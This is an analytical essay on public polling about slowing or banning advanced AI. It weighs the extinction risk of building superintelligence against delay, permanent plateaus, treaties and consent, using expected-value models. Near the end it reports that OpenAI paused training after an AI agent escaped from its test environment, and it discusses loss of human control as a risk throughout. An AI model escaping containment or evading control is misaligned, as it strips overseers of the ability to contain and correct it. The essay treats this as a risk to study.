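Polls since 2025 show that most Americans want to slow AI down. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 adults surveyed said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% wanted development as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so other pollsters might word the questions differently and get somewhat different answers.

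The 64% figure combines people who want to wait with people who want to give up superhuman AI for good, and only the second group chose anything like a permanent restriction. The institute reports the two groups separately for "expert-level" AI, which is less powerful. In that case, 40% wanted to halt development until the AI was proven safe, and 17% wanted it never to be developed.

Polls from autumn 2026 also show concern about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% think AI is developing too fast. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI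 companies. A computer scientist at the university said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

Support for an outright ban depends on the question. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports strong support for the bill, which would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that just over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. But *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it, and are optimistic about AI's scientific advances. These results are compatible, because someone can want ordinary AI to keep improving medicine and still oppose building superintelligence.

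In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people's strongest reasons for not developing advanced AI were the risks of extinction, human enfeeblement and concentration of power. Their strongest reasons for developing it were that it might solve major social and scientific problems and create abundance. Someone with both sets of reasons would presumably be disappointed if medicine and living standards never improved again, but none of the polls mentioned that a ban might lead to this.

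No study or poll described here asks people to choose between human extinction and a world that continues unchanged forever. A small change to Schubert and colleagues' experiment would allow it to do so. Researchers could describe a flourishing future, a permanent plateau and extinction, ask people to rank them, and then ask whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Different groups could read about a good, a drab or a miserable plateau, and about an extinction caused by violence or by people choosing not to have children. It would be important to keep in the study the people who ranked extinction above the plateau and ask them why.

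## What the ranking implies for building, delaying or banning advanced AI

People can work out how much risk of extinction is worth taking for the sake of a flourishing future if they can say roughly how far apart in value flourishing, a plateau and extinction are. People who agree on all the facts but value these outcomes differently can get answers as far apart as 10% and 99.75%.

### The break-even risk

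Suppose that building advanced AI leads to extinction with probability *p* and otherwise to the flourishing future, and that never building it leads to a permanent plateau. If G, S and E are the values of flourishing, the plateau and extinction, building has the higher expected value when

(1 − *p*) × G + *p* × E > S,

which, as long as flourishing is better than extinction, is the same as

*p* < (G − S) / (G − E).

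The top of the fraction is the value lost in a plateau compared with flourishing, and the bottom is the value lost in extinction. Someone who thinks these losses are nearly equal will have a very high break-even risk. If extinction is worth 0, the break-even risk is 1 − S/G. Bostrom's 97% limit comes from the same formula, with 1,400 years of life for G and 40 for S.

The table applies the formula to the good plateau, using several of the valuations from earlier sections.

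| How the outcomes are valued | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Total view, plateau lasts a million years | 99.75% |
| Average view, past lives at +5 | 80% |
| Total view, plateau has as many lives as the flourishing future | 75% |
| Value has an upper limit (the earlier illustration) | 33% |
| Plateau valued at 90% of G | 10% |
| Critical level of 30 | None: building is better at any risk |

With a critical level of 30, the plateau has negative value, so never building advanced AI is worse than certain extinction. Under negative utilitarianism, the flourishing future is worse than the plateau, so building is better than never building only if it is more than 70% likely to kill everyone. These results would make most people doubt the theories, or at least doubt that anyone should act on them directly.

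The formula also assumes that the plateau is certain. If a ban has an even chance of leading to flourishing later, the break-even risk on the total view falls from 99.75% to about 50%.

Building AI could also lead to a bad lock-in, such as a permanent tyranny under which most people are miserable. Suppose this has probability *q* and is as bad as the flourishing future is good, so that its value is −G. With extinction at 0, building is better when

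*p* + 2*q* < 1 − S/G.

A percentage point of lock-in risk counts twice as much as a point of extinction risk, because extinction only removes the good future, while lock-in replaces it with an equally bad one. Someone who values the plateau at 90% of G should refuse to build advanced AI if the chance of lock-in is above 5%, even with no extinction risk. If lock-in were ten times as bad as G is good, the limit would be below 1%.

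Enforcing a ban might also produce a tyranny. On the total view, the million-year plateau is worth only 0.25% of G, so a 1% chance of a locked-in tyranny worth −G would outweigh it. That chance would make little difference to someone who values the plateau at 90% of G.

### Why a high break-even risk does not justify haste

A break-even risk of 99.75% means that launching at once, even at a 50% risk, would be better than never launching. It does not make a 50% risk acceptable, because people can usually launch later, when the danger is lower.

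In 2003 Bostrom estimated how much value could be lost through delay on an impersonal view. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose the equivalent of more than 10 trillion lives. With digital minds the figure is about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 10 million is 1% of a billion. He thought speed matters much more if only existing people count.

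Another cost of waiting is that a different disaster might happen first. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this danger against the danger of the launch. If other disasters have a yearly probability *m*, and a launch after *t* years has a risk *p*(*t*), the chance of getting through both is about

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

This is highest if people wait for as long as the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger percentage each year than *m*.

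Suppose that other disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, the launch risk starts at 50%, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Binder's rule then gives a best delay of about 38 years, which brings the launch risk to just under 1%. In Bostrom's model for people alive today, the best delay is 9.4 years, which leaves a launch risk of about 19%. If safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, people alive today do best with an immediate launch, while Binder's rule gives a delay of about 170 years.

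A delay might also become permanent by accident. Suppose launching now has a 20% risk of extinction and launching later has a 10% risk. On the total view, waiting is better unless it has more than about an 11% chance of turning into a permanent plateau. Someone who values the plateau at 90% of G need not worry about this, because for them the plateau is as good as launching later.

Companies have so far delayed for much shorter periods. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. A six-week delay to superintelligence would be worthwhile on the impersonal view if it lowered the launch risk by about a hundredth of a percentage point. People alive today would need a larger reduction, because about 7 million of them, nearly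 0.1% of the world's population, die in six weeks. But one company's delay may not hold back superintelligence at all if competitors carry on.

The break-even risk is a limit on the combined risk from all models, not on the risk from each new one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and has put his own at 2%. By the formula, this would make going without advanced AI about 98% as good as a successful launch. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release had a 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 of them.

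### Two buttons

The 2025 essay on AI "doom" that describes "existential ennui" also argues that a pause could be more dangerous than building AI. It presents a choice between two buttons.

The pause button stands for a 30-year halt to AI development, with a 15% chance of leading to a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people. The survivors lack the easily reached fossil fuels they would need to industrialise again, so a small population lives on Earth for tens of thousands of years and then dies out. The build button has a 10% chance of killing everyone and leaving AI successors, who settle space and achieve 70% of the value humans would have. The writer thinks people who judge by consequences should clearly press the build button.

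If all goes well in the remaining cases, the pause button is worth about 0.85 × G, and the build button is worth

0.9 × G + 0.1 × 0.7 × G = 0.97 × G.

So the conclusion follows from the premises on the total view, because the survivors of a collapse would add almost no value by comparison. Even if 580 million people lived on Earth for a million years, they would live a total of 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years, compared with at least 10³⁴ in a civilisation that settled space.

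This result holds even if the successors are worth nothing. The build button would then be worth 0.9 × G, still more than the pause button, because its 10% risk is smaller than the pause button's 15% risk. The writer would choose the pause button if the AI just turned everything into paperclips, but these figures do not support that preference.

How much risk is tolerable depends on the successors' value. The build button is better only at risks below 15% if they are worth nothing, but up to a risk of 50% if they are worth 70% of G. Elsewhere the writer puts the chance that we would recognise the successors as valuable at about a third. On that estimate, the limit is about 20%, well below the risks of 50% and 70% that some AI researchers expect.

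The premise about war is the weakest part of the argument. A nuclear war could also start while countries are racing to build AI, so only the extra danger created by a pause should count against pausing. The assumption that the survivors would never recover is also doubtful. If they had an 80% chance of rebuilding and eventually flourishing, the risk of permanent collapse would fall from 15% to 3%, and the buttons would be equally good. The comparison also omits both the benefit of 30 years of safety research during the pause and the danger of launching AI afterwards.

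Someone with different values could accept all the writer's premises and still press the pause button. Pressing it would be right for anyone who thinks a small population with little technology has more than 80% of the value of a flourishing future. For someone who also gives AI successors no value, the threshold would be a third rather than 80%.

The writer says that deliberately bringing about humanity's replacement would be an atrocity, and defends only the acceptance of an unavoidable risk of it. Many people would agree, but the distinction between causing the replacement deliberately and accepting a risk of it doesn't come from the expected values.

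### Whether standing still is safe

A plateau could leave humanity exposed indefinitely to dangers that already exist. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, summarise a 2024 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which the chance of extinction at any moment is proportional to

*C*^ε × *x*^β.

Here *C* is consumption, *x* is the share of output that people consume instead of spending on safety, and the positive exponents set how strongly each affects the danger. Humanity can avoid extinction only if *x* falls towards zero fast enough. On a plateau neither quantity changes, so the danger stays constant and extinction is eventually certain.

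Growth could help if richer societies spend more on safety, as they do in Aschenbrenner's earlier model. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less but still value staying alive as much as ever. Bostrom notes that faster growth in that model can improve humanity's long-run chances even if it increases the danger at first.

In a hypothetical example, humanity faces a 0.2% chance of extinction each year on a plateau, while growth doubles that risk for a century and then removes it. Humanity's chance of surviving the first 100 years is 82% on the plateau and 67% with growth. The chance of surviving 200 years is 67% in both cases. Over 1,000 years, it falls to 14% on the plateau but stays at 67% with growth.

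This is a good argument against freezing the world while it still faces nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but a weaker one for building superintelligence, which adds a danger of its own. Building it sooner would not by itself reduce that danger. A society could also ban superintelligence, keep growing in other ways and spend more on safety as it became richer.

### How much risk a representative person would accept

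Growiec and Prettner also ask when a representative person would prefer to go without AI that could do all human work. Without it, consumption keeps growing by 1.75% a year rather than levelling off. In their main case, successful AI raises growth to 30% a year, failure kills everyone at once, and people discount the future at 3% a year.

The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Here *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. In one version of the model, well-being is log *C*, which rises without limit, and the person accepts a risk of up to about 45%. In a more cautious version, well-being is 1 − 1/*C*, which cannot exceed 1. People who already consume a lot then have almost nothing to gain, and the acceptable risk is only about one in 100,000. Growiec and Prettner consider this version more realistic.

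But the figure of one in 100,000 depends on an implausible assumption about present consumption. The published results match consumption of about 47,000 times the survival minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If people now consume 50 times the minimum, the same calculation gives an acceptable risk of about 1.1%. Comparing AI with a world that has no growth at all raises this only to about 1.8%. The main conclusion still holds, because a cautious person would refuse the 5% risk that the median AI researcher reported in the 2023 survey.

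Both versions leave out longer lives. Bostrom notes that in a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI can also reduce mortality. Another century of life may be worth about as much as the last one, even to someone who has little use for more money. Largely for this reason, the highest tolerable risk can be 97% in one model of people's own interests and about 1% in another.

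The discount rate also matters. In the log version, the person is indifferent between slow growth forever and an AI boom that is certain to end in extinction after 42 years. In the cautious version, the boom has to last 379 years. A 3% discount rate makes a life 379 years from now count for about a hundred-thousandth of a life today, so people who care about later generations for their own sake have good reason to reject it.

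The model supports spending on safety more firmly. Even in the log version, a person living in the AI boom would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

### A temporary ban with no end date

Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Even at that level of risk, a permanent plateau might not be better than building it. If the risk is 99%, building is worth 1% of G, which on the total view is four times the value of the million-year plateau. Someone who holds the total view would therefore have reason to favor a ban only if it led to something better later.

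Yudkowsky and Soares expect a ban on advanced AI to end eventually. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on their book's website, argues that it can't and shouldn't. Researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to make AI in the end, or someone would get round the ban. The page proposes using the time to increase human intelligence through biotechnology, until researchers can make superintelligence safe on the first attempt. It rejects the idea that humanity must either accept the risks of AI or fade out on a single planet. If this plan had even a 10% chance of leading to a flourishing future, the ban would be worth ten times as much as launching superintelligence at a 99% risk of extinction.

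The treaty proposed on the same website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, does not include the plan. It would have no end date, place any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under international monitoring, restrict research, and let countries use military force as a last resort to stop superintelligence. The annotations note that treaties with no end date do not always last. For example, the United States withdrew in 2019 from a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

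Ending the AI treaty in an orderly way would be hard, though. Members could adjust technical limits by majority vote, but a single member could block any change to the treaty's basic purpose. A country that withdrew would have to give up its large groups of chips, and others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. One government could therefore prevent the transition that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

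According to the annotations, agreeing on a positive vision for AI would make negotiations even harder. This is probably true, but a treaty could let a large majority end the ban without specifying what should come next. That would lower the risk of a permanent plateau, but it would also make it easier to end the ban too soon.

### A promise never to build

OpenAI's leaders give human empowerment as a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Taken literally, this ranks a world without superintelligence above even a world where people have lost control but AI looks after everyone well. Someone who cared only about welfare might prefer that world to a plateau without superintelligence, so the statement implies that self-government has value in itself.

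A company could also make the promise sincerely and still take a large gamble. If losing control is worth 0 and the company values a plateau at 60% of G, its break-even risk is 40%, so it could launch with a 30% chance of losing control.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company proposes to keep control by having AI labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment.

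The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. These details will determine whether the proposal leads to a short delay or a permanent ban. If labs could pass a limit whenever they were satisfied with their own safeguards, the limit might delay them very little, but a standard of proof that nobody could meet would stop superintelligence altogether.

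### Gambling with other people's lives

Most of these calculations treat humanity as one person deciding about their own future. Häggström instead compares an AI company to a taxi driver who offers to jump across a rising bridge with a family in the back seat. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but AI companies have not asked the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

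Saving five minutes is not worth such a risk. Even if the driver were rushing everyone to hospital for a life-saving cure, it would be wrong to jump if a passenger refused.

Häggström grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and the same rule would block most other projects that affect large numbers of people. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work he discusses, argues that anything less is not informed consent, because people would have no right to opt out. Häggström instead asks for collective consent, through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He says that nothing like this exists today.

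A vote would be much fairer than a decision by a few companies, but the majority would still be risking the lives of people who voted no. Voters in one country also can't consent for people in other countries, and many people live under governments they cannot vote out.

People cannot have an absolute right not to be put at risk, because even crossing a street may endanger someone else. Häggström accepts that some probabilities of catastrophe are too small to matter. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but does not think this alone settles whether taking the chance would be wrong. People accept small risks from one another's driving partly because nearly everyone benefits from being able to travel. Superintelligence could be defended in a similar way only if the risk were small and the benefits reached the people exposed to it.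 A 20% risk to everyone, taken for medicine that only some people would receive, meets neither condition.

The demand for consent also applies to a ban. Some people who are dying would gladly accept the risk from advanced AI for a chance of a cure, and a ban would deny them that chance. They would have a serious complaint, though most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. Opponents of a ban could also keep campaigning to lift it, while nobody can reverse an extinction. A permanent ban would lack this advantage. People born into a stagnant world would not have consented to it, and they would have a stronger complaint if earlier generations had left them no way to end it.
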